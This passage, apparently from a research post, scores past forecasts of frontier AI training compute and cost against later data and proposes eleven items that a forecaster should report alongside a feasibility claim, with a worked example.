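The cost range comes from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That is 86 million to 396 million chip-hours, or $170 million to $790 million at $2 per chip-hour. Cotra's forecast was therefore too high by 0.1 to 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the superforecasters' was too low by 0.7 to 1.4. Cotra was closer unless the true cost was below $187 million, the midpoint between the two forecasts on a logarithmic scale. Poleg's *The price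 of the frontier*, which uses a separate series based on Epoch AI's data, also puts the cost of the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

This result depends on counting GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had not released by the end of 2024. The tournament's rules counted unreleased models. A scorer who looked only at Llama 3.1 405B, whose details Meta published, would have found a cost of about $55 million and ranked the superforecasters first.

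Unreleased models can also make it hard to show that a forecast was wrong. Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million, and no public model came close to $80 million in those years. But Cotra expected the most expensive run to be unreleased, and nobody can rule out a secret one.

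The superforecasters were wrong partly because many of them applied a modest multiplier to the current cost. One argument was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. They were extrapolating from the pause that had broken the 2018 trend, and that pause was already ending. Cotra worked from what large companies could afford, which produced a more accurate forecast here. After the stock market fell in 2022, she judged a $1 billion run by 2025 to be a little less likely, which also moved her forecast in the right direction.

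The question about price has no single answer. Hadshar judged in 2023 that both forecasts had already missed and that Cotra's was bound to be closer. But the superforecasters had to use a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for large buyers paying two to three times less. For an H100 at 40% utilisation, the possible answers include:

| Price per hour | Precision | FLOP per dollar |
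|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 16-bit | 7.2e17 |
| $0.80, for a large buyer | 16-bit | 1.8e18 |
| $0.80, for a large buyer | 8-bit | 3.6e18 |

The first is almost exactly the superforecasters' number, and the last is almost exactly Cotra's. Each forecast was about right under a definition close to the one its author had in mind, so the fivefold difference between them is weak evidence of who understood the chip market better.

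### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

Sevilla and colleagues made the most detailed feasibility forecast so far, which is that a training run of 2e29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. Nobody can score it yet, but its inputs can be compared with newer data.

| Input | 2024 forecast | Newer evidence | Effect on the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI power in the United States in 2030 | 30 GW | About 50 GW | Higher |
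| Growth in chip supply | 1.3 to 2 times as many chips a year | 2.5 times the computing power a year | Slightly higher |
| Largest campus | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | Approaching 1 GW in 2026 | About as expected |
| Energy efficiency | 1.28-fold a year | 1.33-fold a year at OpenAI | Slightly higher |
| Precision | 8-bit | Unpublished for the largest runs | Unclear |
| Run length in 2030 | 216 days | 100 to 184 days | Lower |
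| Largest developer's share | 33% | 10% to 15% for OpenAI | Lower |
| Share of that in one run | 80% | About half for all research and training | Lower |

The power figure comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which cites projections centred on about 100 GW for AI worldwide in 2030, half of it in the United States. These are still projections, but they are well above the 30 GW that Sevilla and colleagues used.

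The chip forecast was for the number of chips made, while the measured rate is for computing power, which also grows because each new generation of chips is faster. If speed improves about 1.4-fold a year, the forecast implies that the computing power sold each year would grow 1.8- to 2.8-fold. The measured rate of 2.5-fold is in the upper part of that range.

Epoch AI expects the record for a single campus to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion site. That would be enough for 2.3e28 FLOP in 90 days, already within the range of 1e28 to 3e29 that the 2024 forecast gave for a single campus in 2030. But growth may be slowing. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the record doubles every seven months, which would take it from 1.5 million in November 2026 to 6 million by January 2028. Hyperion's plans imply a doubling about every eleven months.

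Dividing OpenAI's estimated computing capacity by its power gives the efficiency figure, which was about 515,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and 917,000 two years later. The agreement with the forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI derived the capacity estimates partly from the power disclosures, using assumptions about which chips OpenAI had.

The evidence on numerical precision is indirect. Nvidia's Rubin chips are about 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, while earlier chips gained only a factor of two, so developers will have a strong reason to switch to 8-bit.

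The assumptions about how developers use their compute have held up worst. In its 2025 projections, Epoch AI started from training runs of 100 days and expected them to lengthen by about 13% a year, reaching 184 days in 2030. Run length could also affect growth, because Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that year it used about as much compute to serve customers as for research and training combined.

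We can combine these changes by starting from the original estimate that 2e29 FLOP takes 6 GW for 216 days. Compute is proportional to both the power and the number of days.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Power for one run | 100 days (FLOP) | 184 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares of 50 GW in the United States | 13 GW | 2e29 | 3.7e29 |
| All of a developer's 12.5% of 100 GW worldwide | 12.5 GW | 1.9e29 | 3.5e29 |
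| Half of that 12.5% | 6.3 GW | 1e29 | 1.8e29 |

A run of 2e29 FLOP therefore looks somewhat more attainable than it did in 2024. The growth in expected power roughly offsets the shorter runs, and even the most cautious case in the table falls short by only a factor of two. If one developer controlled all the chips in service in November 2026, it could do a run of this size in 90 days. The main risk is that the expected power doesn't arrive. With the original 30 GW and a 100-day run, the maximum would be 1.2e29 FLOP.

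Fourfold annual growth from 5e25 FLOP in mid-2024 would have reached about 1.2e27 FLOP by November 2026. The largest site could do about 9e27 FLOP in 90 days, over seven times that projected level. The largest known run, at 5e26 FLOP, is less than half the projected level because of labs' choices or their secrecy, neither of which affects what is feasible.

The site's capacity is a better guide to whether the forecast is on course. One site's capacity for a 90-day run has to grow 2.1-fold a year to go from 9e27 to 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, which is slower than chip sales are growing now. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, the capacity has to grow 2.7-fold a year, which is faster than chip sales are growing.

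### Nesov's estimates for 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, written in 2025, Vladimir_Nesov estimated that a training system in 2028 would cost about $140 billion and could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP. This was an estimate of what the system could do if someone built it, which Nesov called "borderline plausible". In 2026 Nesov put the pretraining run of a 2028 model at 2e28 FLOP.

Nesov's second estimate is lower than his first by a factor of 2.5, but the two are not directly comparable. The first assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 months of training, while the second assumes 8-bit arithmetic and three months. The first also estimates what a system could do, while the second estimates what a company might choose to do with part of its fleet. The table shows each of these differences separately.

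| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2025 estimate as published | 5e28 |
| Same system at 8-bit for three months | 9.5e28 |
| 2026 estimate, if the company used its whole 10 GW fleet | 6.7e28 |
| 2026 estimate as published, using 3 GW | 2e28 |

On a common basis, the two estimates differ by a factor of 4.8. Using only 3 of the 10 GW accounts for a factor of 3.3, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

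Even that 1.4 is probably not a revision. The 10 GW is what Nesov expects a leading company to have at the end of 2027, when it would start training a model for 2028. Nesov expects 17 GW by the end of 2028. With the same chips, that fleet could do 1.1e29 FLOP in three months, slightly more than the system in the 2025 estimate. Nesov's capacity forecast has therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the apparent cut is the difference between capacity and use. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 estimate was for a single training system, while a company's fleet is spread over many sites.

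The 2028 forecast has no score yet, but the same post estimated that OpenAI's Abilene site could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP in 2026. The largest site that year turned out to be Colossus 2, which could perform 4.7e27 FLOP in 90 days at 16-bit precision. As an estimate for the largest site, 4e27 was too low by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude, although Colossus 2 had only just reached that size by November. This comparison doesn't show whether Abilene itself could have trained a 4e27 FLOP model.

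The post also predicted slower growth once spending levels off. If only falling prices drove growth, at 1.4-fold a year, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take about 22 years. At the more recent rate of 1.49-fold, it would take 19. A commenter expected 1.56-fold growth, partly because chip factories would keep expanding. These predictions can't be tested until spending levels off.

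### How many models would exceed 1e26 FLOP?

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many models would be trained in practice with more than 1e26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted two public models at the time and expected 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch AI expected about 10 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028, nearly matching Kumar and Manning's median a year earlier.

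Kumar and Manning reached their numbers by projecting the world's total AI compute, assuming that 30% to 40% would go to training public models, and dividing that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI instead started with the largest run and worked down to smaller ones.

The forecast of 30 is due in less than a month, and labs have enough compute for it to be right. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a run of 1e26 FLOP needs about 16,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The five largest American labs had about 6.1 million at the end of 2025, so they could have done all 30 runs at once with about 8% of their compute.

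But nobody outside the labs knows how many such runs there have been. The forecast covers notable models with a public estimate of their training compute, so the count could fall well short of 30 simply because labs stopped sharing details. The count also depends on what is treated as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but a regulator might count them as two.

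The range around the forecast is also hard to score. The conservative and aggressive scenarios give 10 and 80 models, but the interval score can't be used because Epoch AI described them as plausible extremes without saying how likely the outcome was to fall between them. If the count turns out to be 10, the median forecast will have missed by 0.48.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a 1e27 FLOP run, which closes in June 2027, may be just as hard to resolve, because Claude Mythos could already have passed that level.

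### Which mistakes recur?

The largest errors were about spending, and they went in both directions. Brockman's forecast implied far more spending than companies chose, and the superforecasters expected far too little. Carey underestimated what a company could afford. All of them were forecasting the decision of a few executives, who changed their minds at least twice, when growth paused after 2018 and when it resumed.

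Price forecasts had smaller errors. Lohn and Musser, like the superforecasters, expected compute prices to fall more slowly than they have since 2023. Carey's range of a tenfold fall every 4 to 12 years includes the recent rate, a tenfold fall in about 6 years.

Definitions affected almost every verdict. The ranking of Cotra and the superforecasters depends on whether unreleased models count and whose prices are used. Nesov's apparent revision comes mostly from comparing a capacity with a plan. The count of models above 1e26 FLOP may depend on what labs publish.

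These cases can't show who is good at forecasting feasible compute. Only five of the nine forecasts in the table below have an outcome, and all five depend heavily on how much developers spent between 2018 and 2025, so together they may be little more informative than a single forecast. The forecasts in the table are also ones that people still discuss, so they may not be typical. The two that named a feasible amount of compute, by Epoch AI and Nesov, are unresolved.

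| Forecast | Type | Claim | Outcome so far | Score now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2018 | Practice | Tenfold growth a year until 2023 | 2.1e25 FLOP, not 1.6e28 | Miss of 2.9 |
| Carey, 2018 | Feasibility, upper limit | Trend unaffordable after 3.5 to 10 years | Trend broke within 3 years | None, but not refuted |
| Cotra, 2020 | Practice | $1 billion run by 2025 | $170 million to $790 million | Miss of 0.1 to 0.8 |
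| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Practice, from a limit on feasibility | Trend breaks well before 2026 | Trend had already broken | Brier score of 0.0025, if "almost certain" is 95% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Practice | $35 million run by end of 2024 | $170 million to $790 million | Miss of 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Feasibility | 2e29 FLOP by 2030 | Somewhat more attainable | None yet |
| Nesov, 2025 | Feasibility, conditional | 5e28 FLOP on a 2028 system | Estimate of capacity nearly unchanged | None yet |
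| Kumar and Manning, 2025 | Practice | 45 to 148 models above 1e26 FLOP by end of 2028 | Not due | None yet |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Practice | About 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by start of 2027 | Number unknown | None yet |

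## What should a forecaster report alongside a feasibility claim?

Much of the trouble in scoring past forecasts came from forecasters leaving out details they could have written down in a few minutes, such as whose chip prices they meant and whether secret models counted. Omitting any of the eleven items below makes a forecast harder to score or lets the forecaster explain away a miss.

| What to report | What goes wrong without it |
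|---|---|
| 1. The reading of "feasible" | After a miss, the forecaster switches from what one company could do to what physics allows |
| 2. Who could do it, and by when | Scorers disagree about a run that starts in time but ends late |
| 3. Budget and share of supply | The forecaster can blame any miss on low spending |
| 4. Precision and what counts as training compute | The outcome changes twofold or more with the definition |
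| 5. A full distribution for the feasible maximum | Nobody can score "likely" |
| 6. A separate distribution for the largest actual run | Forecasters predict what labs will do and call it feasibility |
| 7. The chance of an attempt | People who disagree about feasibility can get equal scores |
| 8. The constraint that will bind first | A forecast can be right by accident |
| 9. Dated forecasts for the inputs | Nobody can score anything until the final date |
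| 10. Evidence that would show the claim is too high | The highest forecast always wins |
| 11. The source and rule for resolution | The scorer chooses an answer after seeing the outcome |

### Dates and developers

"By the end of 2027" could mean that the run starts, the run ends, or the developer releases the model by then. Releases are hard to date because they can happen in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave that model to a limited set of organisations on launch day and planned to add paying users over the following days. Releases also depend on decisions made after training, such as Anthropic's choice to hold back Mythos for four months. The end of the run is therefore the best date for a feasibility claim. The forecaster should also give a maximum run length, because doubling the length doubles the compute.

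Who would do the training run can matter even more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 105,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do a run of 1e28 FLOP in a little over three months, while the Horinger site would need nearly four years.

A developer's share of chip supply can mean the chips it owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI warns that the two differ because some developers rent most of their computing capacity from other companies.

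### What counts as an operation

Estimates of GPT-6 Astra's training compute depend heavily on numerical precision. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 GPUs at its Abilene site for 90 to 120 days. If these were Blackwell chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, and ran at 40% utilisation, the total was 8e26 to 1e27 FLOP at 16-bit precision or 1.6e27 to 2.1e27 FLOP at 8-bit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 FLOP, which fits either 16-bit training or 8-bit training at lower utilisation. A forecast of 2e27 FLOP could therefore be correct or about double the actual total.

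The forecaster also has to decide which stages of training to include. Epoch AI's main compute column covers pretraining and any earlier model that the developer built on, but fine-tuning goes in a separate column. Suppose a lab uses 8e27 FLOP for pretraining and 4e27 for reinforcement learning. Together these make 1.2e28, but the main column would show only 8e27 if the database treats reinforcement learning as fine-tuning. A claim that training would reach 1e28 FLOP would then be true only if the forecaster counts reinforcement learning.

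### Checks that need no outcome

If a forecaster gives separate probabilities for "could" and "will", readers can check the forecast for consistency as soon as it is published. For a training run of any size, the probability that someone does it can't exceed the probability that someone could, as long as both use the same definitions. If the forecaster also multiplies the probabilities that a run is feasible, that someone attempts it and that the attempt succeeds, the product should match the probability given by the forecast distribution for the largest actual run.

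Epoch AI used a similar test in its 2025 projections of how many models would exceed various compute thresholds. It added up the power that all the projected training runs would need in 2030, found the total unreasonably high in two of its three scenarios, and lowered its assumptions about investment.

### Naming the source

A forecaster should name the dataset, the column and the date on which the scorer will read it, as well as the organisation, because one organisation can publish conflicting information. An Epoch AI overview page still lists Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data centre, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents. But in November 2026 Epoch AI described Colossus 2, which has about twice as many, as the largest in the world. The overview page also still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though both figures for GPT-6 Astra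 are higher.

The rule should also cover uncertain entries. Suppose the database puts a run at 1.2e28 FLOP, with a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the run reached 1e28 is about 61%. The scorer could use the central estimate and resolve the question "yes", or could average the scores for "yes" and "no", giving "yes" 61% of the weight. The second method is fairer, but either works if everyone knows about it in advance.

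### Extra items for design claims

A forecaster who makes a design claim should also report the architecture, the training data, how fast the model must serve users, and whether it would be worth serving. Otherwise, the forecaster could be wrong about the model and still point to a different one that the same compute could have trained.

For example, a run of 1e28 FLOP might train a mixture of experts with an eighth of its parameters active, at 120 tokens per active parameter. The model would have about 30 trillion parameters in total and need 450 trillion tokens. If only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, the developer might train on the data one and a half times and make the model one and a half times larger, which gives 45 trillion parameters. At 4-bit precision, the parameters alone would take up 22 terabytes instead of 15. The largest Blackwell racks hold 20 terabytes, so the assumption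 about data affects which machines can serve the model.

A forecaster should report the chance that a model can be served well separately from the chance that it can be trained. OpenAI, for example, could train GPT-4.5 but probably couldn't serve it well at first. The forecaster could set a standard for serving, such as 50 tokens a second at a price that covers the model's running costs, and give a 60% chance that the model would meet it.

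### A complete example

A forecaster writes the report below in December 2026 to accompany the claim that a training run of 1e28 FLOP will be feasible by the end of 2027. All the forecasts and limits in it are illustrative.

| Item | Entry | When to score it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | One developer could do it on one campus, whether or not it would be profitable | Definition |
| 2. Who and when | Any developer; the run ends by 31 December 2027 and lasts at most 180 days | Definition |
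| 3. Budget and share | Up to $20 billion at rental prices; every chip on the campus, but no more than 5% of the world's supply | Definition |
| 4. Counting | 8-bit operations count in full; all stages of training count, but not the training of other models | Definition |
| 5. Feasible maximum | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 1.0e28, 1.8e28 and 3.3e28 FLOP; 90% chance of at least 1e28 | June 2028, or as soon as someone completes the run |
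| 6. Largest actual run, under the same definitions | 2.1e27, 5e27 and 1.2e28 FLOP; 16% chance of at least 1e28 | June 2028 |
| 7. Attempt at 1e28 | 20% if feasible, 2% if not; 90% chance that a feasible attempt succeeds | June 2028, if attempts are public |
| 8. First constraint | Working chips on the largest campus, 65%; keeping them running as one job, 25%; anything else, 10% | June 2028, if the evidence allows |
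| 9. Inputs | Largest campus has 1.3 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents on 1 July 2027, and 1.6 to 3.7 million on 31 December (80% ranges) | July 2027 and January 2028 |
| 9. Inputs, continued | Chips sold in the second quarter of 2027 have 2 to 3 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier (80% range) | Autumn 2027 |
| 10. Evidence against | No campus has 800,000 H100-equivalents by 4 July 2027, or a job on 1.5 million can't exceed 21% utilisation | From July 2027 |
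| 11. Resolution | Epoch AI's data-centre, chip-sales and model databases on 30 June 2028, adding the fine-tuning column; a scorer who made no forecast sets the bounds by published rules | Definition |

The middle estimate for the feasible maximum is based on Colossus 2. Its 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do 1.9e28 FLOP in 180 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation. The forecaster lowers this slightly in case so many chips don't work well together on one job. A larger site might open in the second half of 2027, but it would have less time to finish a run.

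The evidence in item 10 comes from the same calculation. A 180-day training run of 1e28 FLOP needs either 800,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation or 1.5 million at 21%. It would also have to start by 4 July 2027 to finish by the end of that year.

The forecast of what labs will do rests on weaker evidence. According to Infobae, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI to train its next model on 400,000 GPUs, but he gave no date. If each GPU is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, they would take 145 days to reach 1e28 FLOP. At the $2.50 to $3.50 an hour that the article uses for Astra, renting them for that long would cost about $3.5 billion to $4.9 billion. A lab could afford that, but it could also stop after 72 days at 5e27 FLOP, the forecaster's middle estimate.

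The three chances multiply to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.16, the same as the chance in item 6. The 2% in item 7 is for grading a failed attempt that nobody can explain.

In 2027, a scorer could grade two of the three input forecasts and look for the evidence in item 10. A completed run of 1e28 FLOP would also settle the main claim early. Everything else has to wait, partly because labs may finish runs in late 2027 and announce the models in 2028. Good early scores on the inputs would make the forecast more credible, but they wouldn't show that the feasible maximum was right, because scoring them doesn't test whether 1.5 million chips can work together.

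### Checking a published forecast

The best published forecast to test against the list is from Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, who forecast in 2024 that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030.

| Item | Reported? | What the forecast contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Partly | "Technically feasible", but with an ordinary share of supply for one company |
| 2. Who and when | Partly | The best-supplied company in the United States; no rule for the start or end of the run |
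| 3. Budget and share | Yes | About $200 billion of hardware; 16% to 40% of supply |
| 4. Counting | Partly | 8-bit precision; no rule for post-training |
| 5. Feasible maximum | Partly | 80% ranges for each limit; the combined result is a single number |
| 6. Largest actual run | No | Investment decisions are out of scope |
| 7. Chance of an attempt | No | "At least plausible" |
| 8. First constraint | Yes | Power, then chips |
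| 9. Dated inputs | Partly | Growth rates and values for 2030, with few dates in between |
| 10. Evidence against | Partly | The likely obstacles, but no thresholds |
| 11. Resolution | No | None |

The forecast covers eight of the eleven items at least in part, far more than most others. Epoch AI also published its code and the sources for its inputs, which the list doesn't require. With these, anyone can calculate the full distribution, get results for the years before 2030, or rerun the model with inputs that match what actually happened.

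Stating a single run length would have improved the forecast most. Its cost estimate assumes a three-month run on 30 million H100-equivalents, one of its chip calculations assumes six months on 16 million, and its power calculation assumes 216 days, which would require about 13 million. All three runs would reach 2e29 FLOP, but they would need different amounts of hardware and power. A three-month run would need about 14 GW, well above the forecast's estimate of 8 GW for what one company could use. A 216-day run would fit within that limit, but its hardware would cost only about $85 billion. A scorer checking whether the budget condition had been met would therefore have two very different cost figures to choose from.

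The forecast also lacks a probability. It states that runs of this size "will likely be feasible" and, in the next sentence, that they will be "very likely possible". If "likely" means 70% and "very likely" means 90%, and the runs prove feasible, the Brier score would be 0.09 for the first phrase and 0.01 for the second.

Epoch AI later published a forecast of what will happen in practice, which partly fills the gap in item 6. In its 2025 projections, the largest training cluster in 2030 costs $200 billion in the median scenario, and $30 billion and $1 trillion in the other two. The median figure matches the 2024 estimate for a 2e29 FLOP run. A reader can assemble most of the missing second distribution, but only by combining two reports with different assumptions.

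### Is this too much to ask?

Eleven items are too many for someone writing a forum post, and a standard that discouraged people from making forecasts would do more harm than good. A short version could have five: the end date and maximum run length, the precision, an 80% range for the feasible maximum, an 80% range for the largest actual run, and the source for resolution. The full list suits organisations that have already built a model, since they have to choose most of these values anyway. Collecting ranges doesn't take long. In March 2025, 13 Epoch AI staff each gave a median and an 80% range for two quantities, all on the same day.

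A vague word doesn't reduce a forecaster's uncertainty, and a wide distribution expresses it better. A figure like 16% can suggest knowledge that nobody has, but rounding it barely changes the expected score. If a forecaster's best estimate is 16% and they report 20%, their expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0016. False precision is a bigger problem for very small probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, the difference between 1% and 0.1% is 3.3 bits if the event happens, and no forecaster has enough data on training runs to tell those chances apart. Forecasters should avoid extreme probabilities unless arithmetic or physics supports them.

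Outsiders can't see what labs intend. Few could have foreseen OpenAI's turn to post-training, for example, which Epoch AI says led to a smaller training run for GPT-5. This is a good reason to keep the two distributions separate, because a poor guess about a lab's plans then won't distort the estimate of what the lab could do.

Outsiders have some evidence about how labs behave. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use and how long 38 frontier language models released since 2020 took to train. A forecaster can start from how labs have used their chips before and widen the range to allow for a change of plan. Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The 2018 forecast by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, missed by 2.9 orders of magnitude. Forecasters who still feel unable to judge can leave items 6 and 7 blank and say so, which at least stops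 readers from treating the feasible maximum as a prediction.

### Which distribution should readers use?

Someone preparing for danger should look first at the upper end of the feasible maximum. In the example, there is a 10% chance that the maximum exceeds 3.3e28 FLOP, more than six times the middle estimate for the largest actual run. The feasible maximum also shows how little warning there might be. If the chips are already in place, a lab that changed its mind could finish a run of 1e28 FLOP in about three months, so work on a safety measure that takes a year to set up would have to begin before anyone outside the lab saw signs of an attempt.

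Such a planner should also check what the definitions leave out. The example covers only training on one campus. If one developer could link a quarter of the AI chips in service in November 2026 and run them for 180 days, it could reach about 1e29 FLOP. Training across campuses is unproven at that scale, but a government worried about a determined rival would want a separate estimate of it.

A planner deciding how much to spend on preparations also needs the probability that someone will do a run of at least 1e28 FLOP, which is 16%. That estimate could become outdated quickly, because a lab can change its plans in a week, while a new campus takes years to build.

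Someone estimating next year's models should use the distribution for the largest actual run and allow for the delay before release. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and models come out six months after training, the largest released model at any time will have used about 2.2 times less compute than the largest completed run. In the example, that lowers the middle estimate for the end of 2027 from 5e27 to about 2.2e27 FLOP. Investors estimating sales and regulators who want a threshold that covers a certain number of models also need the practice forecast. A regulator deciding which data centres should report unusually large jobs needs the feasible maximum, because the rule has to work even for a run that nobody expects.

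Readers shouldn't average the two distributions. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between the example's middle estimates is about 9.5e27 FLOP, which is too low as an estimate of what a lab could do and too high as an estimate of what one will probably do.
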